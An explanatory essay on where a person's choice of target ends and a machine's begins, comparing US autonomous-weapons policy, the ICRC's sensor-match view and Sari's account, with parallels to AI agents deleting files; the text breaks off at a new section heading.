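# Carrying Out a Chosen Action and Choosing Its Target: Where the Line Falls in Weapons and AI Agents

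## The question and the terms it needs

Target selection means determining which particular person, thing, account or system an action falls on. The phrase comes from military practice, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon describe it as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) found no authoritative or universally accepted account of what selecting a target involves. The same problem arises wherever people hand tasks to machines that act on things, including AI agents that delete files, send messages and pay bills for their users. The dispute is over whether there is a principled line between making a choice and carrying out one that a person has already made.

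### Four orders

A naval officer with a missile that can steer itself can order it to strike the ship the officer is tracking, the cruiser in a particular formation, or any ship of that class in a set area of sea for the next two hours. The officer could also just order it to keep the strait closed.

With the tracked ship, the officer has chosen the target before launch, and the missile only has to reach it. With the formation, the officer has chosen a small group of actual ships, and the missile must find the right one among them. If the formation turns out to have two cruisers, the missile must also select one without instructions for doing so. With the box of sea, the officer may never have seen a ship. The box may be empty when the order is given, and the missile may sink a ship that sailed in ninety minutes later. The order to keep the strait closed doesn't specify even a class of ship,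 so something in the system has to work out what closing the strait requires, which vessels threaten that, and whether striking ships is the way to do it.

A person can give the same four kinds of order to an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment service. The person might say "Delete this file," "Delete one of the three drafts I marked," "Delete anything I haven't opened for a year" or "Free up some space." Whether they concern ships or files, the four orders have the general forms *this one*, *one of these*, *any of this kind here* and *bring about this result*.

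Different orders can lead to the same final action. The same missile sinks the same cruiser, or the same command deletes the same draft, and nobody can tell from the wreck or the last line of the log alone which order was given. The orders differ in who chooses the target, which shifts from the person to the machine. *Bring about this result* also lets the machine choose the action, since an agent told to free up space might compress some files or empty a cache and delete no document at all. *Any of this kind here* is therefore the more useful test case, because the person has fixed the action, the place and the description, and has left only the target open.

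### The vocabulary of targeting

To detect something is to register that it is there, such as by a radar return or a warm patch against a cold sea. To identify it is to say what it is, which can mean either classifying it (a cruiser of a certain class) or recognising it as an individual (the cruiser the officer was tracking an hour ago). To select it is to choose it as the thing to act on. To engage it is to use force against it.

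In practice, identifying a target and selecting one are not clearly separated. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced "determination" with "identification". Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, describes how states negotiating over autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva dropped "identify" from their draft definition in May 2025 and restored it that December. Part of the difficulty is that "select" ordinarily implies choosing one of several candidates by some criteria, while a weapon that strikes the first thing to fit its target description may never compare candidates.

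A homing weapon carries a seeker, the sensor and logic that find an object and steer the weapon towards it. The seeker compares what it senses with a target profile, a stored description. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists heat, light, movement, shape and weight among the things a sensor may measure, and gives the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle as an example of a profile. Profiles can be very crude. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, and a pressure mine's target profile is only a minimum weight. Whether crude or detailed, a profile of this sort describes a type of target, and anything that gives off the right signals fits it, including a decoy.

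In lock-on before launch, the seeker has already locked on to an object when the crew fires, so a person has the chance to check what it is. In lock-on after launch, the crew fires first, towards a place where they expect the target to be, and the seeker finds the object in flight. What it locks on to then depends on what is in the acquisition basket, the area in which the seeker can detect and lock on to an object once it switches on. If the officer's cruiser is alone in the basket, the missile hits the cruiser or misses. If a ferry is there too, the seeker has to use the profile to tell the two apart. Crews therefore plan the shot so that, as far as possible, the basket holds only the ship they mean to hit. The US directive treats a weapon that relies on such planning as one meant to strike what its operator selected.

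Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the US categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

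The labels are less firm than they look, because they describe how a military uses a weapon at least as much as how an engineer built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, marketed as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call once the drone has found a potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. "In the loop" means that a person could have rejected the target, but it doesn't specify who or what proposed it. With the Altius, the drone finds and proposes the target, and the operator approves it.

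### The vocabulary of software agents

An AI agent acts through tool calls. Each call consists of an operation (delete, send, pay) and its arguments (which file, which person, which account). When the user says "delete this file", they supply both, and the model copies the file's name into the call. When the user says "delete anything I haven't opened for a year", they supply the operation and a test for choosing the files. The model lists the folder, reads the dates and fills in the names itself. A tool call lists the operation and its target separately, unlike a missile, where the seeker, guidance computer and fins handle both together. Anyone who reads the conversation and the log together can often see where the target's name came from.

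Scope is the set of operations and objects that someone has authorised the agent to use or affect, such as files in one folder only or payments up to a certain sum. Much like the box of sea, scope limits where the agent may act but doesn't specify what it should act on. A file being within scope therefore doesn't mean that anyone has asked the agent to delete it.

The parallel between weapons and agents is loose in at least one place. A full file path picks out one file or none, whereas a radar signature matches everything that gives it off. An agent given a path therefore seems to need nothing like a seeker, but people seldom supply a path. They say "the Henderson contract", and the agent has to search. If it finds two contracts with that client, it is in the same position as the missile facing two cruisers.

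### Why anyone wants a line

One reason the line matters is responsibility. If a missile sinks the wrong ship, an officer who chose that ship was mistaken about the ship, while an officer who released the missile into an area of sea was, at worst, mistaken about the missile and the area. These mistakes have different remedies. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. If that is right, someone is responsible for the strike in both cases, but what they are responsible for still depends partly on whether they chose the target.

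A case in Just Security shows how quickly this becomes awkward. Aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it twenty minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Suppose the drones hunt for them one at a time within the area the brigade marked out, and one of their strikes breaks the laws of war. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but did the commander also choose the lone vehicle that a drone found under some trees? According to Just Security, it is unclear whether command responsibility would reach that far.

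Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take every feasible step to check that what they mean to hit is a military objective. To apply the rule, a lawyer needs to know who decided, and when. Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific object under attack, not just to its category. Somebody can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without establishing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari uses the term individuation for the missing step of tying a description to the one object about to be acted on. Where a weapon finds its own target, individuation can only happen after launch, and the weapon has to do it. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal determination themselves, and therefore that they must assess every possible strike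 when they activate the weapon. Sari and the ICRC both accept that the machine finds the target, but they disagree about whether a person can have finished the legal work beforehand.

A line between carrying out a choice and making one would also help decide when a machine should ask a person for approval. An agent that asks before every deletion is useless for clearing out a folder of four thousand files, but if it never asks, its user discovers any damage only later. With such a line, the machine would ask when it had picked the target itself. US weapons policy already works roughly like this, since a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use can skip a senior review that many autonomous weapons have to pass.

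For weapons, the ICRC adds the moral argument that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use them and the human dignity of the people they strike. This argument doesn't apply to an AI agent deleting a draft, so part of the case for a line in war has no counterpart in office work, even if the line turns out to fall in the same place.

### Four views and four questions

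Under US policy, the test is whether a person picked the particular target, which can be an individual object or a discrete group, such as one formation, but not a class of ships. The ICRC holds that the machine selects the target whenever a match between its sensor data and a stored profile determines what it strikes, regardless of who wrote the profile. On a more permissive view, a machine chooses only when it sets its own criteria, so a weapon working from a human description is carrying out a human choice. Sari doubts that there is a single line, because selection is a series of tasks divided between people and machines, from deciding what kinds of thing are eligible to confirming the object at the end.

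The four positions differ on who or what selects the ship in the officer's box of sea. Under US policy and in the ICRC's view, the missile does. On the permissive view, the officer does. Sari holds that the officer and the missile each do part of the selecting. The disagreement comes down to four questions.

It is unclear whether choosing a description means choosing whatever fits it. Someone who orders the catch of the day, for example, has chosen a meal but not a particular fish. The law is also unsettled. It forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some read those words as allowing a class of targets, while others insist that, for autonomous weapons, they mean one specific target. In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group put on record an understanding that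 draws the line between *one of these* and *any of this kind here*. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a formation that the attackers have themselves identified counts as a specific group of targets. A class within which the system works out which objects to engage does not, and a weapon that strikes on that basis still falls within the definition of an autonomous weapon. This gives diplomats a boundary, but it is still open to argument why identifying a formation should be enough when describing a class is not.

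How far ahead can a person choose a target? The officer who fires at a tracked ship chooses it shortly before it is hit, while the officer who sends a weapon to search a box of sea decides up to two hours before. Some weapons can wait longer. In that time, a ship can surrender or take survivors on board and still match the description in the weapon's memory.

Does approving an object as a target count as choosing it? When a machine proposes one object and a person approves it, the person could have refused. But the person may never have seen the other candidates, and accepting or refusing one object is a more limited choice than selecting among several.

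Does the line also apply to software? A file has its own name, a user can sometimes restore it, and the Geneva Conventions don't specify who must check it before deletion. But an agent can get through several hundred files in the time a missile takes to reach one ship.

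## The view that a person must pick the particular target

Under US policy, a weapon has selected its target if no person picked out the particular thing it strikes. The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The same missile is therefore semi-autonomous when an officer orders it to hit a particular target or one of a specific group, but autonomous when the order is to hit any target of a certain kind in an area.

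A semi-autonomous weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end. In June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its course after losing its radio link, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate by itself. Under the US definition, such a drone is still semi-autonomous as long as it engages only what the operator picked.

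A weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets inside the Pentagon. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and a similar group of three has to approve it again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need either approval, and neither do some autonomous ones, mainly supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

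None of this bans autonomous weapons. The directive has a category for weapons that engage with nobody in the loop, and a procedure for approving them. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Even defence officials have misunderstood this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says of Pelini, "He is simply wrong". In 2026 a defence official made much the same claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human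 operator "has always been in the loop".

### How the wording changed

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), made the same distinction in vaguer terms. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that it did not radically change the original. That seems right for most of the document, but the glossary may be an exception.

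The change to the term "operator" is small. In 2012 the drafters defined an operator as a person who operates a weapon system, and they usually wrote "human operator". In 2023 they dropped "human" and widened the definition to a person who operates "a platform or weapon system". An operator is still a person by definition, so a machine can't fill the role.

"Specific target group" changed more. The 2012 text used the phrase without defining it, which left room to argue that all the tanks of one model were a specific group. The 2023 glossary defines it as a "discrete group of potential targets", and gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. It excludes a general class of targets and also a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". It is unfortunate that the glossary uses "particular" for both what it includes and what it excludes,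 since a particular flotilla is a set of actual ships and a particular model of tank is a kind of tank.

The switch from "determination" to "identification" in the definition of target selection is harder to interpret. Determining that a target "is to be engaged" means making a decision, while identifying a target may only mean recognising it. Both versions also list "identifying potential targets" among the jobs that a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. The 2023 text therefore uses the same word for what the operator must do and what the machine may do. The phrase "for engagement" separates the two tasks, since the operator identifies a ship as one to attack, while the machine identifies it as, say, a cruiser. That distinction is workable, but "determination" made it more clearly.

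### Missiles that find the ship in flight

Lock-on-after-launch weapons are hard to fit into this definition because the seeker hasn't locked on to anything when the crew fires. The Department of Defense has still classed them as semi-autonomous since 2012, provided the crew relies on tactics, techniques and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the only targets in the acquisition basket when the seeker switches on are ones an operator has selected.

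Suppose the officer's cruiser is 100 kilometres away and the missile flies at 250 metres a second. During the 400-second flight, a ship making 30 knots can move about six kilometres in any direction. If the seeker can search a circle of that radius, and the officer knows that no other warship could get into it, the missile will find either the cruiser or nothing. The officer selected the cruiser, so the missile is semi-autonomous even though it found the ship itself. If the officer instead fires the same missile at the same patch of sea without having seen a ship there, and sets it to attack any cruiser it detects, it is working as an autonomous weapon.

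The class therefore depends on how people use a weapon as well as on what it can do. The condition is also looser than it sounds, because maximising a probability means getting it as high as circumstances permit. In a crowded strait that may not be very high, and the directive sets no minimum. Read literally, the clause concerns other *targets* in the basket, not other objects, so a ferry beside the cruiser wouldn't affect the classification. Other rules cover the ferry, such as the duty to use the weapon with care and in line with the law of war. The area the cruiser could be in also grows with time. Over two hours the cruiser could move some 110 kilometres, and few crews could vouch for everything inside a circle that size.

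### Why draw the line there

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz argued for this criterion in a 2015 paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz had not yet taken up his Pentagon post. The United States defended the criterion again in a working paper to the Geneva expert group in September 2025.

One argument for this criterion is that it requires a person to make a decision about identifiable things. An officer who picks a particular ship can ask what it is, whether anyone has confused it with another, and what is moored beside it. An officer who has chosen only a class of ship and an area of sea can't answer those questions, because there may be no ship there yet. Scharre and Horowitz accordingly made autonomy depend on whether a human has decided to engage the specific targets, not on how much of the sensing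 and steering the machine does.

The rest of the case concerns existing weapons. Homing torpedoes and missiles date from the Second World War, and commanders have long treated them as ways of hitting what they aimed at. If every weapon whose seeker can tell one object from another selects its own targets, armed forces have been using autonomous weapons for some eighty years, and a ban would either outlaw much of what navies and air forces own or need a long list of exceptions. This is a good reason for a government to prefer the definition, but a weaker reason to think it correct, since a definition drafted to exempt existing weapons would exempt them whether or not they choose their targets.

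### Choosing within the group

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued in 2015 that the semi-autonomous class includes weapons that choose their targets. The list of functions permitted in that class supports his argument, because a missile that may acquire, track, identify and rank targets does most of what anyone would call choosing. If an operator selects a flotilla of five ships and the missile attacks the second largest because its software ranks that one highest, the operator didn't choose that ship over the other four.

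A defender of the directive can grant this and still deny that it matters much. An operator who selects the flotilla has judged every ship in it a proper target, so a person has already considered whichever ship the missile hits. Belonging to the flotilla also differs from fitting a description. If a sixth ship of the same class wanders in and the missile hits it, the missile has hit a ship that nobody picked. Under an order to hit any ship of that class, the sixth would be as valid a target as the others. This difference is a principled reason for the directive to treat a formation and a class differently.

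The reply works for five ships that somebody has looked at, but much less well for a column of two hundred vehicles. The column is still a discrete and particular group even though no operator has examined each vehicle, and the directive sets no upper limit on the size of a group.

Gubrud's charge is also harder to answer when the missile has to find the flotilla itself. In flight, it must identify the right ships using only its sensor and a target profile. Defenders can say that the missile is recognising a target a person has already chosen, and they are right as long as the crew has kept other candidates out of the basket. If the basket contains several flotillas, the missile's processing determines which ships are hit, and that processing might have been exactly the same if nobody had selected a target.

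### What "intended to" lets through

A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if somebody *intends* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself fits both definitions if its owners intend an operator to select every target. Intention decides whether the senior review applies, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if nobody intends it to function as an autonomous weapon in any mode.

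The worry is that intentions are easy to declare and easy to change. The Department of Defense has some answers to this. Since 2023, acquisition officials have had to record the finding that a weapon is for an exempt use, before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify the weapon for any other purpose. A 2012 engineering rule also required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 drafters left that rule out, although it constrained the machine itself and not just the people using it.

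Outsiders can check little of this. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full senior review. That could mean either that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or that the semi-autonomous class was broad enough to cover whatever was proposed.

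The obvious repair, classifying weapons only by what they can do, would make every missile that locks on after launch autonomous, because a crew can fire any such missile into a stretch of sea where they have seen nothing. The directive would then no longer match how existing weapons are classified in practice. Anyone who wants to keep ordinary homing missiles in the semi-autonomous class has to look at how people use them, and it is hard to describe a use without mentioning what the user meant to hit.

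### The formation that scatters

Intention doesn't settle every case either. Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July 2026, described a commander who launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The commander's intention was clear at launch, but Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt the tanks separately would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. He wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be.

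A tank averaging 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so the members of the formation could be anywhere within an area of roughly 300 square kilometres.

Whether the commander's selection still holds depends on what the commander selected. If it was the formation as an arrangement of vehicles, that formation no longer exists. If it was the individual tanks, they remain selected under the trees, but the drones may be unable to tell them from other tanks of the same model. A drone that then attacks any matching tank in the area is treating an order to hit *one of these* as an order to hit *any of this kind here*, which the 2023 glossary expressly excludes.

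A defender of this view has some possible replies. If the brigade knows that there are no other tanks in the area, the reasoning about acquisition baskets applies, and any tank that a drone finds is one the commander picked. A reconnaissance drone that follows each tank from the formation to its hiding place would also preserve the link between the commander's choice and the tank attacked. If neither is possible, the directive still requires a system to break off or get further input from an operator when it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. The 2012 version mentioned only time, so the revision helps here. But asking an operator requires a working radio link, and breaking off requires drones that can tell the formation has gone, which drones built to recognise tanks may not be able to do.

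So the US criterion needs a condition that is missing from its definitions. Picking a particular target determines what a weapon will strike only while a person or sensor keeps track of which object was picked.

### The overdue update and the Senate bill

Tan was writing because the directive was due to change. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026 (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available.

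The memorandum does not address target selection. It calls for controllable AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Someone who watches an autonomous weapon and can switch it off has that ability, so an update could satisfy the memorandum while giving less weight to who picked the target. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't especially concerned about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

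Congress already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor to it, according to a provision reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill goes further and would turn the directive's review process into law. The committee finished marking up the draft on 10 June 2026. Liang says its path through the full Congress is uncertain, and the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

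On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill that deals directly with the definitions, S.4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a specific target group almost exactly as the directive does, including the exclusion of classes and models. But under the bill a weapon is autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because the bill uses "or" instead of "and", a missile that only homes in on the ship its officer picked would seem to count as autonomous, and no clause excludes lock-on-after-launch weapons from the definition. The bill also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", whereas the directive's exemption depends on intention.

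These changes would meet much of Gubrud's objection, but they would also cover homing missiles that have always been treated as ordinary in practice. That effect is limited because the bill's requirements apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets, so an old heat-seeking missile would presumably not be covered.

The bill would also restore and add to the 2012 rule on lost communications. An unmanned weapon that lost its link could attack only what an authorised operator had already selected, which could be single targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets". This wording lets an operator select a class of targets, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of semi-autonomous weapons that covers only individual targets and discrete groups.

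## The view that the machine selects whenever a sensor match decides what is struck

The ICRC's sensor-match test does not depend on what the operator intended. On this view, a person who sets a target profile has chosen only a category, and the match then determines which object is struck, where and when. Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, takes much the same position.

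For the missile to hit a different cruiser, an officer firing at a tracked cruiser would have to pick another one, but if the officer fired into the box of sea, the same order could lead to a different cruiser being hit just because that one sailed in first.

### Firing at a place and firing at a description

Richard Moyes set out the mechanism in Article 36's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper of August 2019. With an ordinary gun or bomb, a commander decides when to use force and directs it to where they believe the target is. The weapon needs no description of the target, which can be anything that has a location. With a naval mine or a missile-defence system, the commander relies on a profile of what to hit and sets the area and period in which the weapon may act. The weapon then compares its sensor readings with the profile and strikes when they match, without a person assessing the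 readings. Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process".

In its position on autonomous weapon systems, the ICRC (2021) wrote that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. A user can know some of these without knowing the others. A crew that fires a homing missile at a tracked cruiser knows the object, but not exactly where the missile will hit it, because the cruiser is moving. An artillery crew knows the place and time, but its shell can hit a bus that nobody chose if the army lorry the crew aimed at has driven off and the bus has pulled up there.

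The ICRC also gives a shorter test, which is whether a person chooses the specific target. By that test, a person selects the target of a missile fired at a tracked cruiser. Moyes's division by "where and when" is less clear on this case, and he lists "certain guided missiles" among the weapons that apply force to a "what".

### What a proxy leaves out

An engineer can write a profile only in terms of what the sensor measures. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes when anything heavier than 10 kilograms compresses a spring. Its designer had enemy soldiers in mind, but a child or a goat can weigh enough to set it off. Moyes draws two overlapping circles, one for the things a user means to hit and one for the things that fit the profile. The circles can nearly match, as with a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. But a very narrow profile may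 miss an intended target whose signal differs slightly from it.

Moyes also describes a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander means to use against armoured vehicles. Suppose the area contains five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian cars, all with their engines running. If the weapon strikes once and is equally likely to hit any of the twenty, it has a one in four chance of hitting an armoured vehicle. If ten more cars arrive, the chance falls to one in six, although the profile and the commander's intention haven't changed. He concludes that commanders have to know everything that fits the profile, including things they don't want to hit.

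A better sensor would help with the cars, but a signal alone can't establish an object's legal status. In law, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's 2026 position paper gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only during that use, but its shape and engine heat may stay the same afterward. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The ICRC sees less risk with tanks, warships and military radars, which are military by nature and have signatures that seldom resemble those of civilian objects.

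One proposed remedy is to add exceptions to the profile, so that a weapon holds its fire if it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this makes civilians responsible for being recognisable, whereas the law presumes things to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. The exception would not protect an ambulance with a muddy emblem. Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as the crew doesn't supervise it less because of the feature.

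### How the ICRC's wording changed

The ICRC started with a list of four "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Its statement to the first Geneva meeting of experts on the subject, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), named them but didn't explain what selecting added to acquiring and tracking.

A year later, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC made the earlier steps part of selection, so that selecting a target meant to "search for or detect, identify, track" it. This covers nearly everything a weapon does before it applies force, including much of what an ordinary homing missile does on its way to the ship its crew chose. In a paper for the following meeting, the ICRC (2016) added "select" to its definition of selecting. That is circular, but the addition may reflect a sense that searching, identifying and tracking left something out.

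The 2021 position replaced the list with a description of how the strike happens. The weapon triggers its own strike in response to its surroundings, based on a "generalized target profile" in which technical indicators stand in for the target. The ICRC put it more simply as weapons that "fire themselves". The 2021 definition was better because it addressed what determines which object is struck, instead of only listing the tasks the machine performs.

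The 2026 paper keeps that account and adds that autonomy in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. According to Sari, the ICRC proposed in 2025 that the Geneva group again list "identify" separately, defined as scanning an environment and matching what is there against a profile, and the group's drafts have since adopted part of the ICRC's approach.

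The ICRC has also changed how it writes about decisions. In 2016 it wrote that machines "can and do effectively take decisions" that people delegate to them through programming. In 2026 it distanced itself from proponents who describe a weapon as making a "decision", because a human always decides to launch. But it still writes that the system selects the target, so in its current usage a machine can select a target without making a decision.

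### The case for the criterion

The criterion's main attraction is that an inspector can check much of it from the design. The circuit diagrams and software show whether a sensor reading can lead to a strike with no person in between. The inspector does not have to find out what a commander meant, whereas under the US directive the owners' intentions can decide how a drone is classified. Moyes calls a definition of this kind "neutral" because it describes how systems work. It applies equally when the sensor and the gun are on different vehicles.

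This advantage is smaller than it looks. An inspector can't tell from a missile's design how a crew will use it. Because the ICRC excludes locking on to a pre-defined target, the inspector also has to know whether the crew had a particular ship in view and whether anything tied the missile to it. But an investigator could look for much of this in radar logs and launch data, which are better evidence than a commander's account of their own intentions.

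The criterion also treats simple and sophisticated sensors alike. According to the ICRC, many experts see no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons. A definition that covered only the most sophisticated machines would exclude those with crude target profiles, which are often the most likely to match the wrong thing. The criterion still applies as recognition improves, because even a missile that never mistook a ferry for a cruiser would determine which cruiser it sank.

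The ICRC is less persuasive when it claims that autonomous weapons "weaken precision and accuracy" because their users know less about the eventual target. Moyes lists the ability to strike more precisely, or with less force, among the perceived advantages of weapons that use profiles. A munition that homes on a tank could well do less damage to the surrounding area than a barrage on the field where gunners think the tank is. The criterion only determines whether a person chose the object, which is a separate question from whether the weapon hits the right one.

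### Mines and booby-traps

A mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. A booby-trap goes off when somebody disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something that seems safe, such as opening a door. In both cases the victim sets off the weapon, and the person who laid it may be miles away. The ICRC calls these devices "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

Sari disagrees. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, and he argues that such devices typically apply no criteria for telling targets apart and compare nothing, but "merely react to environmental stimuli". In his view, they do no more selecting than missiles that home in on a target their operator has already picked, which do none.

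He is right that a mine compares nothing, but it does discriminate crudely. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine detonates only under a load of more than 150 kilograms, so a person can walk over it safely. Diplomats have argued about this threshold because an anti-vehicle mine with a sensitive enough fuze works much like an anti-personnel mine.

Mines are also hard to separate cleanly from the weapons that Sari accepts as selecting targets. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match. If it attacks the first match it finds, then, like a mine, it never compares one possible target with another. The remaining difference is that the Harpy searches for targets while a mine stays in place. But the ICRC's 2016 paper describes torpedoes that sit in underwater capsules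 for long periods and can then attack by themselves. The capsule stays in place like a mine, then sends a torpedo after a target.

A command-detonated mine, which explodes when a soldier watching the road presses a switch, is a more telling comparison. It can carry the same explosive and destroy the same vehicle as a mine that the vehicle sets off, but the soldier has looked at that vehicle and chosen to blow it up. The ICRC's view depends on the absence of that choice when the vehicle sets off the mine, whether the fuze is a spring or a computer.

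This reply works, but it changes what the view establishes. It is natural to say that no person chose a pressure mine's victim, but strained to say that the mine did. There may have been no choice of victim. So a sensor match shows that the person didn't pick the object, but it doesn't always show that the machine picked it in any sense beyond registering the match. The first point may be enough for someone working out what the soldier who laid the mine is answerable for, but it is less help to anyone who wants to know what counts as a machine making a choice.

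Booby-traps complicate the distinction. Suppose a saboteur wires a bomb to a particular officer's desk drawer. A test based on intention would treat the bomb as carrying out the saboteur's choice of that officer. But the bomb will kill a cleaner who opens the drawer first, because the trigger responds to the drawer opening, regardless of who opens it.

### Homing missiles and air defence

The most common objection is that the criterion covers too much. Sari reports that at the Geneva group's first session of 2026, some delegations warned that the draft wording could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can already use lawfully. The ICRC has never denied that its definition covers existing weapons. Its 2016 paper described missiles and torpedoes that crews fire into an area, where the weapon's sensors and programming select a specific target. Its 2021 list of autonomous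 weapons included "certain missiles" and the air defences on warships. The examples in the 2026 paper include close-in air-defence weapons but not missiles. That omission and the exclusion for locking on suggest that the ICRC has moved some way towards its critics' position.

Defenders of this view mainly reply that classifying a weapon as autonomous doesn't mean calling for a ban on it. In 2015 the ICRC told states that it was not "at this time" seeking a ban or a moratorium. A year later it defended the broad definition as a way to learn what makes existing weapons acceptable. Missile defences, for instance, have one task, fire mostly at objects, operate within a limited area and time, and have operators who can switch them off. On this approach, these limits make the weapons tolerable, and they would be harder to notice if the definition excluded such weapons.

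Moyes (2019) takes the same approach in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*, starting with a broad category, prohibiting some ways of functioning within it, and putting the rest under obligations meant to keep them under human control. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for bans on weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on weapons that target people. It would allow the rest under limits on their targets, area, duration and number of strikes, with human supervision and no civilians present.

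The law on mines has developed in a similar way. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. By 1996 they had added rules on fencing, monitoring and the working life of landmines. A year later most of them banned mines designed for a person to set off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC favors a similar distinction for autonomous weapons generally. In August 2026 it again urged the Geneva group to prohibit those that target humans and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature.

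This answers the complaint that the definition would outlaw many naval weapons, but it doesn't fully reassure a government that relies on homing missiles, because a weapon that counts as autonomous would still face the limits. If a missile fired into the officer's box of sea counts as autonomous, the ICRC's rule about civilians would forbid firing it whenever ferries and merchant ships are present, which is most of the time in a busy strait. Governments may also have noticed that the ICRC sought no bans in 2015 but two in 2021. These are good reasons to negotiate hard over the rules, but they don't affect whether the officer chose the ship.

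## The view that a machine chooses only when it sets its own criteria

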